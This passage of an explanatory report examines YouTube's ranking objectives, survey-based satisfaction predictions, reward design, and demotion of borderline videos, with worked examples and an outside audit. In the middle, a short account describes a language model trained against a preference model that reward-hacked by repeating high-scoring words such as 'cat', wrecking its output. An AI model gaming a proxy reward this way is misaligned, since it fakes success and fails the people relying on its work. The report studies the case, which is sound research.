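| Satisfied engagement | +0.23% |
| Unsatisfying engagement | −0.93% |
| Five-star answers | +0.48% |
| One- and two-star answers | −1.89% |
| Likes | +0.53% |
| Dislikes | −1.11% |
| Dismissals of recommendations | −3.03% |

The changes are small, but other generators also supplied candidates and a separate model still ranked them. The figures for satisfied and unsatisfying engagement need some caution because they depend on predicted ratings. Survey answers were too rare to cover most views, so the researchers used another model to predict the missing ratings and described its scores as "ground truth". That model had a different design and inputs, but if it also learned from survey replies, it could share the same reply bias.

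Likes, dislikes and dismissals are more independent evidence, because the researchers did not use them to train the satisfaction predictor. Likes rose, and dislikes and dismissals fell, as they would if viewers were more satisfied. But most viewers never press these buttons, so these signals also reflect an active minority.

The results don't show whether the site gave up any engagement to achieve this. If all engagement is either satisfied or unsatisfying, a 0.23% rise in satisfied engagement and a 0.93% fall in unsatisfying engagement would increase the total only if satisfied engagement made up more than about 80% of it. The researchers don't give that share.

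## How YouTube combines several objectives

A candidate generator's objective affects which videos reach the ranking stage, but a separate model ranks them. By 2019 that model predicted clicks, viewing time, likes, dismissals and ratings for each candidate, and these predictions often favor different videos. People watch the sensational compilation (C) for twice as long as the real highlights (B), but far more of them would rate B highly. Engineers therefore have to decide how much extra viewing time makes up for a lower rating.

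To see how much depends on this decision, suppose YouTube scored the four invented videos like this:

score = clicks × minutesᵃ × satisfactionᵇ

A larger exponent gives a prediction more influence, and an exponent of zero removes it.

| a (minutes) | b (satisfaction) | Order |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | A, C, B, D |
| 1 | 0 | C, D, B, A |
| 1 | 0.5 | D, C, B, A |
| 1 | 1 | D, B, C, A |
| 0 | 1 | B, D, C, A |

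Every row uses the same predictions. A more accurate model would improve those predictions, but it wouldn't determine which row to use. The rule that combines the predictions, and the live tests engineers use to tune it, therefore determine what YouTube optimizes in practice.

### Expert networks and hand-tuned weights

*Recommending What Video to Watch Next* (Zhao, Hong and colleagues, 2019) describes the model that ranked suggestions on YouTube's watch page, where a video plays. The model has engagement tasks, which predict clicks and time spent watching, and satisfaction tasks, which predict likes, dismissals and ratings. It estimates a probability for yes-or-no behavior such as a like, and is trained to minimize squared error when predicting amounts such as a rating.

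A single network can make all these predictions from shared layers, but what helps it predict clicks may make it worse at predicting ratings. The engineers therefore added several small networks, called experts, and gave each task a gate that sets how much it draws on each expert. With *n* experts, task *k* receives

fₖ(x) = gₖ₁(x)f₁(x) + … + gₖₙ(x)fₙ(x)

Here *x* represents the viewer, the video and the situation, each *f* on the right is one expert's output, and the gate's weights *g* add up to one. Two tasks can use the same experts or different ones. In the trained model, engagement tasks often shared several experts, while satisfaction tasks relied on a few.

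The table gives the results of live tests on YouTube. Each change is relative to an ordinary shared network that needs 3.7 million multiplications.

| Model | Multiplications | Time spent on recommended videos | Survey ratings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Larger shared network | 6.1 million | +0.10% | +1.89% |
| Four experts | 3.7 million | +0.20% | +1.22% |
| Eight experts | 6.1 million | +0.45% | +3.07% |

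The eight-expert gain came partly from extra computing, since the larger shared network also improved on the baseline, and partly from the experts. Viewing time and ratings rose together, so better predictions can serve both goals. The paper gives no error margins, which matters most for the smallest changes.

The engineers also corrected for a video's position on the page. People click more on videos near the top, partly because those videos are better and partly because viewers see them first. A model that ignores this will overrate videos that were shown near the top and keep putting them there. Zhao and colleagues added a small side network whose only inputs are the position and related information such as the device. During training, the system adds this network's output to the main network's, so the side network can account for clicks that come from position. When ranking, the system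 leaves the position blank.

This correction raised the engagement measure by 0.24%. Giving the position to the main network lowered it by 0.07%, and training the main network to ignore position changed it by 0.01%. The researchers don't report how the correction affected survey ratings.

The system multiplied the predictions together to get a final score, using weights that engineers tuned by hand for the best performance on both engagement and satisfaction. When one setting gave more viewing time and another gave better ratings, someone at YouTube had to choose between them, and the paper doesn't explain how they made that choice.

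### Scoring a video by what it adds

By 2024, YouTube was tuning its formula with Bayesian optimization, in which the results of earlier trials determine which settings to try next. Wu and colleagues built a network called the Learned Ranking Function to replace that formula. It has roughly 10,000 parameters and takes the larger model's predictions as inputs.

The function relies on a cascade click model, which assumes that a viewer looks down the page one video at a time. At each video, the viewer clicks with probability *c*, leaves the page with probability *e*, or moves on to the next. The chance of a click on the third video is therefore

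(1 − c₁ − e₁) × (1 − c₂ − e₂) × c₃

Wu and colleagues then estimate what a click is worth. Someone who leaves the watch page may return through the homepage or search, so leaving has some value to YouTube too. The engineers define a video's lift as

lift = future reward after clicking the video − future reward after leaving the page

Future reward is the total that YouTube expects from the viewer's later activity across the site, with later rewards counting for less. The value of a page is the reward expected after leaving, plus each video's chance of a click multiplied by its lift. Under these assumptions, the best order ranks videos by

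score = c / (c + e) × lift

The fraction is the chance that the viewer clicks, given that they either click or leave at that video. It can reverse an order based on click probability alone. Suppose a page has two videos:

| Video | Clicks (c) | Leaves (e) | Lift | c × lift | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 10% | 20% | 6 | 0.60 | 2.00 |
| Y | 5% | 1% | 4 | 0.20 | 3.33 |

Putting Y on top is slightly better when leaving is counted, although X looks three times as good as Y when it is ignored. With X on top, a fifth of viewers leave before they see Y, and the page's total is 0.60 + 0.70 × 0.20 = 0.74. With Y on top, the total is 0.20 + 0.94 × 0.60 = 0.76. A model that includes leaving can also count the objections of people who never click, such as the listener annoyed by the reply girls, if such thumbnails make people leave the page.

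The first version multiplied the ordinary click-through rate by lift and produced the 0.21% gain over the old formula. Replacing the click-through rate with the fraction added another 0.66%, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.60% to 0.72%.

To estimate lift, the engineers train one network on pages that viewers left without clicking, to predict the reward that followed. A second network, trained on clicks, estimates how much more reward followed than if the viewer had left. Estimating this difference directly did 0.12% better than estimating the rewards for clicking and leaving separately. But people who click may already be in the mood to watch more, so some of the estimated lift may come from their mood rather than the video. The model can correct for this only as far as its information about viewers allows.

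### A gain on one page and a loss overall

Wu and colleagues also tested the system without lift. They set the value of leaving to zero, so each click got credit for all the reward that followed it. The part of the satisfaction metric that came from watch-page recommendations rose by 0.2%, but the metric for the whole site fell by 0.46%. Both changes were well outside the margin of error.

In an invented example, a viewer who leaves the watch page will bring a future reward of 8 through the rest of the site. Video P has a click probability of 0.8 and a reward of 10 after a click, while Q has a probability of 0.5 and a reward of 14. Lift counts only the reward above 8, so P scores 0.8 × 2 = 1.6, Q scores 0.5 × 6 = 3, and Q goes first. If leaving is instead counted as worth nothing, P scores 0.8 × 10 = 8 and Q scores 0.5 × 14 = 7. P then goes first because it is more likely to be clicked, although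 8 of the 10 in reward would have come anyway.

The watch page's own metric was meant to stand in for the good of the whole site, but when the system optimized that metric alone, it rose while the sitewide metric fell. A team responsible only for the watch page would have launched the change. The sitewide metric has a similar limit because it covers only YouTube. If someone leaves to go to bed, the calculated value of leaving includes the videos they watch the next day but not the benefit of the sleep.

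A later test also produced a larger gain on the watch page than across the site. In *Tokens are All You Need*, Li, Yuan and colleagues (2026) tried a more compact way of giving YouTube's models information about a video's content. "Satisfied engagement" rose by 0.80% on the watch page but by 0.09% across the site. If the watch page accounted for about 11% of the site's satisfied engagement, its gain alone would explain the site-wide increase. If it accounted for more, losses elsewhere must have offset some of that gain. The paper doesn't give the watch page's share.

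### Minimum levels for secondary objectives

YouTube has other objectives besides its main one, and Wu and colleagues treat them as constraints. The system tries to make the main reward as large as possible while keeping each secondary reward above a minimum. It does this by adding the secondary lifts to the main one:

combined lift = lift₁ + w₂ × lift₂ + … + wₘ × liftₘ

When the weights are fixed, a technical change can unintentionally alter the balance between objectives. For example, engineers might choose a weight when predictions of a secondary reward range from 0 to 1. If a new model's predictions range only from 0 to 0.5, the same weight gives that objective half as much influence.

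The Learned Ranking Function keeps recalculating the weights. It occasionally moves a random candidate video to the top of the page and records the rewards that follow. It uses these videos to check how closely the combined lift correlates with each secondary reward, and looks for weights that reach a required correlation while changing the main objective as little as possible. Choosing the videos at random makes the check less dependent on what the current ranking favors.

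One alteration to the model's architecture moved a secondary objective by 13.15% before this change but by only 1.46% afterwards, which Wu and colleagues consider small for that metric. This single example is good evidence that the balance became more stable.

Setting a minimum for a secondary reward reflects a different value judgment from giving it a fixed weight, under which more of that reward always raises a video's score. With a minimum, the secondary reward may have no effect until it falls too low. If there is only one secondary objective, the system sets its weight to zero when the main reward alone meets the minimum. Although the weights are automated, engineers still choose the minimums by tuning them in live experiments.

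### The link to the survey research

Wu and colleagues name YouTube as their platform, while the research on survey replies and reward shaping didn't name one. They define the main reward as "user satisfaction on watches" and describe it as similar to a metric in the 2021 reward-shaping paper. That paper's live tests measured satisfied engagement, with a model predicting the ratings that viewers hadn't given. So YouTube's main reward is probably engagement that counts for more when the viewer is predicted to be satisfied.

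This is the strongest public evidence that survey predictions are central to YouTube's ranking. It comes from engineers describing a system they had launched on the site. The earlier experiments now seem very likely to have taken place on YouTube too, though this evidence doesn't prove it. The word "similar" also leaves open which kinds of engagement count and whether the reward still drops to zero below a cutoff.

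The link also weakens the tests. Wu and colleagues refer to the same earlier metric when they describe how they judged the new system, so the training reward and the measure of success are closely related. Suppose satisfied viewers reply to surveys more often, and the rating model therefore overestimates how much viewers enjoy a certain kind of video. The ranking would then show more of those videos, and the change would look like an improvement in the test. Zhao and colleagues reported actual survey ratings, which are a more independent check, although they also come only from people who reply.

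### Rewards in the papers of 2025 and 2026

YouTube also uses rewards to train the language models that now generate candidates. The reward for the Gemini-based generator built by He and colleagues is handcrafted, but they don't give its formula. Adding the generator's candidates raised satisfaction with Shorts by 0.39%, a larger gain than for long videos.

A business rule can override such a reward. Su, Katsman and colleagues (2026), in *Vectorizing the Trie*, restricted a similar generator to about 20 million videos from the previous seven days. As the model builds a video's identifier piece by piece, the system assigns zero probability to any piece that would lead to an older video. Views of videos up to a week old rose by 5.1% in a feed of short videos. Satisfaction rose by 0.15% in a "strategic user segment", but the researchers don't define the segment or give a figure for everyone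 else.

Training a language model directly on a reward can fail badly. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2025), who work at YouTube and other parts of Google, describe one such case in *User Feedback Alignment for LLM-powered Exploration in Large-scale Recommendation Systems*. Their model suggests topics that a viewer hasn't explored on a short-video platform with billions of users. When they trained it to score highly on a second model, which predicts viewers' preferences, it began repeating words that scored well, such as "cat". After 5,000 training steps, only 2% of its answers were in the right format, down from more than 99%.

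The solution was to keep the two models separate. The first model now produces five times as many suggestions as before, and the second picks the best of them. The second model still scores suggestions using a proxy, based on how often viewers respond with "positive playback", but it can only choose among suggestions from a model that hasn't learned to exploit that proxy. In live tests, this increased both positive playback and the range of topics people watched.

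*Mend the Measurement Gap* (Chang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a model for Shorts that combines behavior and survey-style feedback differently. Viewers swipe through Shorts without choosing each video, so a long view may come from enjoyment or inattention. One part of the model predicts normal feedback, given the video's length, the viewer's habits and the session. Another part explains differences from that prediction with three numbers: how much the viewer consumes, how actively they respond, and whether the response is positive or negative.

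The ranking score uses the first and third numbers but leaves out active response, because angry viewers can be as active as delighted ones. Leaving it out addresses the problem reported in the reply girls' case, where dislikes seem to have helped videos rank higher. In live tests, the model raised YouTube's main measure of viewer enjoyment on Shorts by 2.67%. This gain can't be compared directly with those from the Learned Ranking Function, which used a different metric.

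YouTube's ranking formula also uses predicted ratings directly, according to *Learning to Alleviate Familiarity Bias in Video Recommendation*. The system first divides each predicted rating by the average prediction for videos that are equally familiar to the viewer. Suppose a video from a favorite channel has a predicted rating of 4.5, which is average for favorites, and a video from an unfamiliar channel has a predicted rating of 4.2, where the average is 3.5. Their adjusted scores are 1.0 and 1.2, so the unfamiliar video moves ahead.

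The researchers call this removing a bias, but people may actually enjoy familiar channels more. In that case, the adjustment trades some predicted satisfaction for variety. The size of its effect is also uncertain. The researchers report that the share of viewing spent on new videos rose by 0.83 percentage points, but the printed confidence interval, −0.08 to +0.10, doesn't include that figure.

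YouTube has begun to automate the design of the reward that its ranking model learns to maximize. *Self-Evolving Recommendation System* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes Gemini agents that write and test changes to the model, including the code that defines its reward. The reward is a proxy, and the agents look for a version that improves "north star" metrics in live use. One agent proposes changes and tests them on past data, and another chooses which to try on viewers. An agent can also look for ideas in viewing records, for example by checking whether videos that people share also get more watch time.

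YouTube has launched several of the system's changes. People still choose the north star metrics, rank them by importance and set limits on side effects, so these choices now matter more than any one reward formula. The published instructions to the agents replace the metrics' names with labels such as "Metric#1". The paper's summary gives the target as long-term engagement, while its main text refers to long-term satisfaction.

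### What YouTube has not published

The papers describe the structure of the ranking formula but omit the details that would show what it favors. They don't give the hand-tuned weights from 2019, the names of the secondary objectives or the minimum levels that YouTube requires for them. They also omit the exact formula for the main reward and how much a predicted survey rating changes a video's score compared with a minute of viewing.

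Nor does "satisfaction" have one meaning across the papers, as their measures of success show.

| Source | Measure | What it includes |
|---|---|---|
| Zhao and colleagues | Satisfaction | Survey ratings |
| Wu and colleagues | Long-term cumulative satisfaction | A metric from the reward-shaping research |
| Wang and colleagues (2025) | User satisfaction | Watch activity and numbers of active users |
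| Li and colleagues | Satisfied engagement | Long watch time and actions such as likes and saves |

A rise in "satisfaction" may therefore mean that viewers gave higher ratings, or only that they watched more. The weight given to the survey term matters just as much. In the formula at the start of this section, with minutes at full weight, the sensational compilation stays first until the exponent on satisfaction reaches about 0.39, and it stays above the real highlights until the exponent reaches about 0.89. At either value, YouTube could accurately say that it ranks videos by satisfaction as well as watch time.

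## Demotion of borderline videos

Giving satisfaction more weight helps the conspiracy documentary (D), which has the largest share of satisfied viewers among the four invented videos. YouTube handles such videos with a separate policy. In January 2019 it announced that it would reduce recommendations of borderline content, meaning videos that come close to breaking its Community Guidelines, and of videos that could misinform people in harmful ways. Its examples were a phony miracle cure for a serious illness, the claim that the Earth is flat, and blatantly false claims about events like 9/11. YouTube expected the change to affect less than 1% of the content on the site.

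YouTube often uses "borderline" for two categories of video, those that come close to breaking its rules and those that make false factual claims, and it treats both the same way. A video that sneers at a religious group may come close to the hate-speech rules without making a false factual claim, while a flat-earth video may not come close to breaking any rule. The policy applies only to recommendations. A demoted video stays on the site, can turn up in search results, and may still be recommended to its channel's subscribers.

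### Why demotion is an override

In *On YouTube's recommendation system*, Goodrow concedes that flat-earth videos may satisfy their viewers, but writes that clicks, watch time, surveys, shares and likes "can be overruled" by the company's responsibility to its users and to society. A YouTube leaflet also lists "responsibility signals" under a separate heading from appeal, engagement and satisfaction.

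YouTube hasn't published how much it demotes borderline videos. Suppose that a video's score is the number of valued minutes per 1,000 impressions, and that YouTube divides a borderline video's score by ten.

| Video | Valued minutes | Multiplier | Score after demotion |
|---|---|---|---|
| B, real match highlights | 240 | 1 | 240 |
| C, sensational compilation | 216 | 1 | 216 |
| D, conspiracy documentary | 408 | 0.1 | 41 |
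| A, misleading fight clip | 6 | 1 | 6 |

B now comes first, although nothing about D's viewers has changed. Without the demotion, a more accurate satisfaction model would still rank D first. Any multiplier below about 0.59 puts B ahead of D. Demotion lowers only D, and the ordinary measures still determine the order of the other videos. C therefore also moves up a place, even though most people who click on it would not rate it highly.

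The multiplier may be close to zero in practice. In a January 2022 version of its page on recommendations, YouTube said it does not "proactively" recommend a borderline video unless the viewer subscribes to the channel. Goodrow, however, used the word "demoted", which suggests a lower rank.

Demotion must mainly affect the minority of viewers who would enjoy borderline videos, and for them YouTube is putting a judgment about harm ahead of their own opinion of the video. Goodrow reports that most viewers don't want borderline videos recommended to them, that many find them upsetting, and that surveys show they satisfy only a very small portion of viewers. But a recommender that predicts each person's survey rating should already keep these videos away from people who dislike them. Because those predictions have errors, demotion may also prevent some unwanted recommendations that the predictions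 miss.

### From raters to classifiers

People outside the company first judge whether a video is borderline. YouTube's *The Four Rs of Responsibility, Part 2*, a post from December 2019, explains that each video in the sample gets up to nine opinions, and that medical doctors assess claims about specific treatments. The raters follow the same published guidelines that Google uses for rating search results. A separate group of reviewers enforces the Community Guidelines and removes videos.

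Raters consider whether a video is inaccurate, misleading or deceptive, whether it is insensitive or intolerant, and whether it could cause harm. YouTube combines their answers into a score for how likely the video is to be borderline or to contain harmful misinformation. Engineers use the raters' consensus to train classifiers, which are models that sort videos into categories. The classifiers process hundreds of thousands of hours of video every day, and the ranking system demotes the videos they label borderline.

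Raters also judge how authoritative a video is by considering the speaker's expertise and reputation, the main topic, whether the video delivers what it promises, and whether it is satire. On news and information topics, YouTube promotes videos that score high. The conspiracy documentary could therefore be recommended less both because it is demoted and because a competing video from a news channel is promoted.

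Because borderline videos are rare, even a good classifier can demote many videos by mistake. Suppose 1% of 100,000 videos are borderline, and the classifier catches 90% of them while wrongly flagging 1% of the rest. It flags 900 borderline videos and 990 others, so more than half of the demotions are errors. A stricter threshold would wrongly flag fewer videos but also miss more borderline ones. YouTube calls its systems "well-tested" but doesn't give their error rates.

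### Demotions before 2019

YouTube had overridden the objective before 2019. Goodrow traces the practice to 2011, when YouTube built classifiers to identify racy and violent videos and kept those videos out of recommendations. In 2015 the company noticed sensational tabloid videos on homepages and demoted them. A year later it began predicting which videos showed minors in risky situations, and removed those from recommendations too.

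In 2017 YouTube limited recommendations of videos with supremacist content and switched off features such as comments and sharing for them. YouTube's *Our ongoing work to tackle hate* reports that views of these videos fell by 80% on average. Because YouTube applied several restrictions together, the figure doesn't show how much of the drop came from limiting recommendations.

Goodrow writes that over two and a half months, demoting tabloid videos raised watch time by 0.5% compared with having no limits. This was surprising because a ranking that favored watch time had presumably been showing those videos because people watched them. If demoting them increased total viewing, some viewers must have watched other videos for longer or come back more often. Wu and colleagues later found a similar gap when a change that looked good on the watch page lowered the sitewide metric.

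Goodrow uses this result to answer the suspicion that YouTube profits from borderline content. He adds that many advertisers avoid such videos, so YouTube loses a chance to earn money each time someone watches one. Both points are plausible, but the 0.5% figure has no error margin and concerns celebrity gossip and similar content, so it might not hold for conspiracy videos.

His other evidence is weaker. He points out that people upload far more videos claiming the Earth is flat than videos claiming it is round, and that the flat-earth videos get far fewer views on average. But by 2021 YouTube had been demoting flat-earth videos for two years, which would itself reduce their views. An average over all uploads also doesn't show how long people watch a flat-earth video when the system recommends it.

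### The figures of 50% and 70%

YouTube reported two reductions in 2019. Its June post now states that watch time of borderline content from recommendations had fallen by over 50% in the United States. A copy on Google's India blog is otherwise almost identical but gives the fall in "the number of views". These are different measures, and YouTube had more reason than most companies to distinguish them. Both statements could be true, since views and watch time fall by the same percentage if the average view stays the same length.

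The more precise December figure is a 70% average drop in US watch time from "non-subscribed recommendations", meaning recommendations of channels the viewer doesn't subscribe to. According to a footnote, the drop compares the 28 days from September 17 to October 14, 2019, with when YouTube first acted in January. YouTube credited more than 30 separate changes. Firstpost's *YouTube announces 70 percent decline in watch time of borderline content* noted that YouTube described none of them in detail and didn't disclose how many videos it had been recommending before or after.

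A 70% fall in viewing from one source can mean a much smaller fall overall. For example, if Americans watched 1,000 hours of borderline video a day through non-subscribed recommendations and another 1,000 through search, subscriptions and links, a 70% fall in the first would cut the total from 2,000 hours to 1,300, or by 35%. The total would fall by less if people searched for the videos they no longer saw. Goodrow wrote in 2021 that borderline content got most of its views from sources other than non-subscribed recommendations, which the 70% figure doesn't cover.

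The figure also depends on which videos YouTube recognized as borderline. Videos that its classifiers missed add nothing to the total. The classifiers changed during 2019, and YouTube doesn't say whether it applied the later ones to January's viewing. In June it also banned some supremacist videos. Any that had counted as borderline would have stopped adding watch time once they were removed.

No published figure gives the total time people spent on borderline videos from all sources before and after the demotion. YouTube also has not published how many people stopped watching these videos or what those people watched instead. Outside the United States, it reports only that watch time from recommendations fell.

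### A goal of 0.5%

According to Goodrow, YouTube also set a goal of keeping views of borderline content from recommendations below 0.5% of overall views on YouTube. This figure is unrelated to the 0.5% rise in watch time after the tabloid demotion. The leaflet and a later YouTube page limit the goal to recommendations from channels the viewer doesn't subscribe to, and don't specify what the 0.5% is a percentage of. A mirrored YouTube help page puts worldwide consumption of borderline content from recommendations at "significantly below 1%" of all consumption from recommendations.

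If recommendations bring in 70% of views, an often quoted estimate, then 0.5% of all views equals about 0.7% of recommended views. The total number of views matters more than this difference. Out of every billion views, 0.5% is five million, so YouTube could meet its target and still recommend borderline videos to a great many people. YouTube said in December 2019 that meditation videos had more daily watch time than borderline content and harmful misinformation combined. This makes the category sound small but doesn't give its size.

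### An outside check

Faddoul, Chaslot and Farid (2020) tested YouTube's claims from outside the company in *A longitudinal analysis of YouTube's promotion of conspiracy videos*. They started from 250 of the most-subscribed English-language channels, followed recommendations until they had 12,000 channels, and kept about 1,100 that covered news and information. Every day from October 2018 to February 2020, they recorded the first 20 suggestions for what to watch after each channel's latest video. They analyzed the 1,000 most recommended videos of each day, and more than eight million recommendations in all.

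To find conspiracy videos among these, they trained a classifier on about 1,100 examples, using each video's transcript, title, description, tags and top 200 comments. In a test on 340 other videos that they labeled by hand, 78% of the videos it flagged were conspiratorial, and it flagged 86% of the conspiratorial ones. To allow for false alarms, they weighted each flagged video by its probability of being conspiratorial, so a video with a score of 0.7 counted as 0.7 of a video.

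They calculated the share of conspiratorial recommendations in two ways. The raw share counts every recommendation equally. It peaked at almost 10% around the end of 2018, fell steadily from April 2019 and reached 3% at the start of June. The weighted share gives more weight to recommendations that appear beside popular videos, because more people see them. That share peaked at almost 6%, reached its low in May 2019 and then rose again. By February 2020 it was only 40% below its level when YouTube announced the policy.

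| Source | What fell | Period | Fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| YouTube, June 2019 | US watch time from recommendations | Since January 2019 | Over 50% |
| YouTube, December 2019 | US watch time from non-subscribed recommendations | January to September–October 2019 | 70% |
| Faddoul and colleagues | Weighted share of recommendations beside news and information videos | January 2019 to February 2020 | 40% |

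The 70% and 40% figures can both be right, because YouTube measured minutes watched and the audit measured what the site recommended. Their categories differ too. YouTube's includes hateful videos with no conspiracy theory, and the researchers' includes conspiracy theories that YouTube may have judged harmless. The audit also found that conspiracy recommendations had surged just before the announcement, so any later level looks better against January 2019 than it would against an ordinary month.

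The best evidence that YouTube acted deliberately is that ten channels accounted for more than 20% of the conspiratorial recommendations before April 2019 and less than 0.5% afterwards. Ordinary changes in taste are unlikely to explain that drop. The researchers also found few recommendations of videos about a flat Earth, miracle cures or 9/11, the three subjects YouTube had named, and none of conspiracy videos about the new coronavirus. But YouTube kept recommending videos about aliens, religious prophecies and QAnon, a political conspiracy theory. Faddoul and colleagues conclude that YouTube can detect such videos when it wants to, and that what it demotes depends more on policy than on technology.

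Over the same period, the share of conspiratorial recommendations going to five other channels rose from less than 0.5% to 25%. These channels included Fox News and the Science Channel, and the researchers suggest that YouTube had exempted them as trusted sources. The classifier may have inflated this rise. Comments supply 64% of its total weight, so an ordinary news report could score highly because of what viewers wrote underneath it. Words such as "nasa" and "ancient" also raise a video's score, so ordinary science videos could score highly too. Weighting by probability corrects for such errors on average, but not when they cluster in a few channels.

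The audit used no viewing history, so it recorded only recommendations that weren't personalized. Someone who regularly watches conspiracy videos would have seen more of them, and the researchers couldn't tell whether those personalized recommendations fell at the same rate. Studying whether viewers moved toward extreme channels requires data on real people. The audit is good evidence that YouTube substantially reduced non-personalized recommendations of conspiracy videos, and that part of the reduction didn't last. The researchers offer three possible reasons for the rebound, without choosing between them: creators may have learned to get around the classifiers, YouTube may have replaced manual work with automation, or it may have relaxed its criteria.

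### Objections to the policy

Some critics objected that nobody could tell what "borderline" meant. When Gizmodo asked who decided which videos were borderline, a spokesperson replied, "We don't determine what is borderline under our policies", and described the raters as "everyday people across the US". The company pointed to its public guidelines, a document of more than 160 pages that Google wrote for web search. The spokesperson would not explain on the record how much of it applied to videos. The spokesperson's reply also understates YouTube's part, because the company chooses the questions raters answer, the guidelines they follow and the score at which demotion begins.

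Goodrow gives a better answer when he explains why YouTube doesn't simply remove these videos. He writes that misinformation changes quickly and often lacks the clear consensus that exists about terrorism or child safety. This is a good argument for demotion over removal, since people can still find a wrongly demoted video. But it is also a reason to worry about demotion, because if people can't agree on what counts as misinformation, nine raters and a classifier will sometimes reduce the audience for one side of a real dispute.

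Another objection concerns a private company's power over lawful speech. In *YouTube attempts to improve recommendations by burying controversial, borderline content* (2019), Holtvluwer warned that without clear standards, voices at the edges of debate would slowly lose their place in it. YouTube said in its announcement that the videos remain available and that the change balances free speech against its responsibility to users. Keeping the videos available has some value, but so much viewing comes from recommendations that a small channel could lose most of its potential audience without breaking any rule.

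No video has a right to a recommendation, and any ranking puts some lawful speech lower than the rest. Ranking by watch time had already pushed down short, useful videos. Demotion is different because YouTube applies it for what a video claims or how it treats people, even when viewers want to watch the video. It therefore needs more explanation than a low ranking based on predicted watch time.

YouTube has considered further measures, including disabling the share button on borderline videos and breaking links to them, because people also find such videos through other sites. Neal Mohan, then its chief product officer and now its chief executive, discussed these options in 2022 but worried that preventing shares might "go too far in restricting a viewer's freedoms" (Tubefilter, 2022). YouTube thus distinguishes between sending someone a link, which it treats as the viewer's speech, and recommending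 a video, which it treats as its own.

Creators object that YouTube doesn't tell them when it demotes their videos. Its help page for creators describes the policy on borderline content but doesn't mention notices or appeals, although it calls communication and transparency with creators a priority. A creator whose views halve can't tell whether a classifier flagged the channel or viewers lost interest. If more than half of the flags were wrong, as in the invented example, hundreds of creators would have a good case for an appeal without knowing it. YouTube might fear that notices would teach people to evade the classifiers, though Faddoul and colleagues suggest that people may have learned to do so anyway. But YouTube notifies creators when it removes a video, which carries a similar risk.

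### The policy in 2026

On September 23, 2025, a lawyer for Alphabet, YouTube's parent company, wrote to the House Judiciary Committee, which was investigating government pressure on technology companies. According to Reason (2025), the lawyer wrote that Biden administration officials had pressed the company to remove COVID-19 content that did not break its rules, and that the company had continued to set and enforce its policies independently. PPC Land's *Google reverses censorship policies after congressional probe* reports that YouTube would offer a chance to return to creators it had banned under COVID-19 and election rules that were no longer in effect.

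Jamie Raskin, the committee's senior Democrat, disputed the account of pressure. Raskin (2025) quotes interviews with Alphabet employees. When the committee asked a YouTube vice president about attempts to coerce the company into "reducing" COVID-19 content, the vice president answered "Not that I can recall". That is weaker than a denial, but it is consistent with the letter's statement that the company made its own decisions.

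The reported commitments cover bans and removals but not demotion. The committee's chairman, Jim Jordan, also announced that YouTube would never use outside "fact-checkers" to censor speech. However, in May 2026 YouTube's help pages still described third-party evaluators whose feedback helps train the recommendation system.

YouTube's description of the policy has become vaguer. The 2022 page defined borderline content and explained how raters identify it. By June 2026, YouTube's *Recommendations* no longer contained the word "borderline". It states that the system considers "the reputation and the quality of a channel" when deciding how, when and to whom to show its videos, and that evaluators help the company understand how an average viewer might perceive them. In March 2026, however, the help page for creators still had a section on reducing borderline content and harmful misinformation.

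The new vocabulary probably predates the letter to Congress. Bernard (2025), in *Platforms Report to EU Regulators Under DSA*, compared the risk reports that Google submits to the European Union each year and found that "misleading information" had replaced "misinformation", and "high-quality sources" had replaced "authoritative sources". Google's *Report of Systemic Risk Assessments 2025* (2025) covers the year to June 2025, and its file name is dated August 28. The softer wording doesn't prove that YouTube's ranking became more lenient, and Bernard warns that companies may omit things from these reports merely to save space.

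The rules that define "borderline" have also changed. CBS News reports that YouTube retired its separate COVID-19 rules in 2024 and now applies a broader policy on medical misinformation. *YouTube now allows more harmful misinformation on its platform* (Fielding, 2025) describes training materials, first seen by The New York Times, that tell moderators to leave some videos up even if as much as half of the content breaks the rules. *YouTube will "protect free expression" by pulling back on content moderation* (Whitwam, 2025) explains that the exception is for videos in the public interest. Some videos that YouTube would once have removed now stay on the site, but YouTube hasn't explained whether it counts them as borderline and demotes them, or treats them as acceptable and recommends them freely.

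The evidence best supports the reading that YouTube still demotes borderline videos but describes the practice less definitely. Some officials believe the demotion is too strong. In February 2026 the Iowa Attorney General's *Attorney General Brenna Bird Urges YouTube to Stop Censoring Conservative Voices* (2026) announced a letter from 16 states alleging that YouTube appeared to be suppressing conservative channels, including The Blaze. The announcement gives no viewing figures. Alphabet had already stated in its own letter that bias toward a viewpoint is against the company's values and business interests. Without notices to creators or published error rates, outsiders have little to check either side's statement against.

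Romero (2026) reports in *YouTube says Shorts recommendations won't surface unoriginal content* that YouTube extended its limits on recommendations to unoriginal Shorts in October 2026. Viewers may enjoy a copied clip as much as the original, so YouTube is again overriding what they like, this time for the sake of creators.

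## Whether recommendations led viewers to extreme videos

In the year before YouTube announced that it would demote borderline videos, critics accused its recommender of making viewers more extreme. They blamed the objective, and their argument runs like this:

1. The recommender maximizes watch time.
2. Extreme videos hold people's attention longer than moderate ones.
3. The recommender therefore suggests videos that are more extreme than the ones people started with.
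4. Viewers who follow these suggestions become more extreme themselves.

The first premise was broadly true from March 2012 until YouTube added survey predictions, probably in January 2017, and partly true afterwards. But the third statement doesn't follow from the first two. YouTube's 2016 ranking formula used expected watch time per impression, which depends on clicks as well as minutes. If 1% of viewers click on an extreme video and stay for 20 minutes, it averages 0.2 minutes per impression. A moderate video that 5% click on and watch for six minutes averages 0.3. The model also estimates this separately for each viewer, so the extreme video may rank first for people who already like such videos and low for everyone else. The argument works only if extreme videos average more minutes per impression even among people who started with moderate ones.

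Liu, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Short-term exposure to filter-bubble recommendation systems has limited polarization effects*, distinguish filter bubbles from rabbit holes, which critics often conflate. In a filter bubble, people get more of what they already watch, while in a rabbit hole they get videos from their own side that become more extreme over time. Any system that predicts what people will watch tends to produce some filter bubble, whether engineers measure clicks, watch time or star ratings, but critics of watch time claim that optimizing for it creates rabbit holes.

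### Tufekci, Chaslot and Bergen

Zeynep Tufekci (2018), in *YouTube, the Great Radicalizer*, made the best-known accusation that YouTube's recommendations led viewers to extreme videos. While writing about Donald Trump's 2016 campaign, she watched videos of his rallies, and YouTube began suggesting and automatically playing white supremacist rants and Holocaust denial. She then opened another account and watched videos of Hillary Clinton and Bernie Sanders, and YouTube recommended left-wing conspiracy theories about the September 11 attacks. Videos about jogging led to ones about ultramarathons. Tufekci concluded that YouTube "may be one of the most powerful radicalizing instruments of the 21st century" and suggested that the cause was Google's interest in selling advertising.

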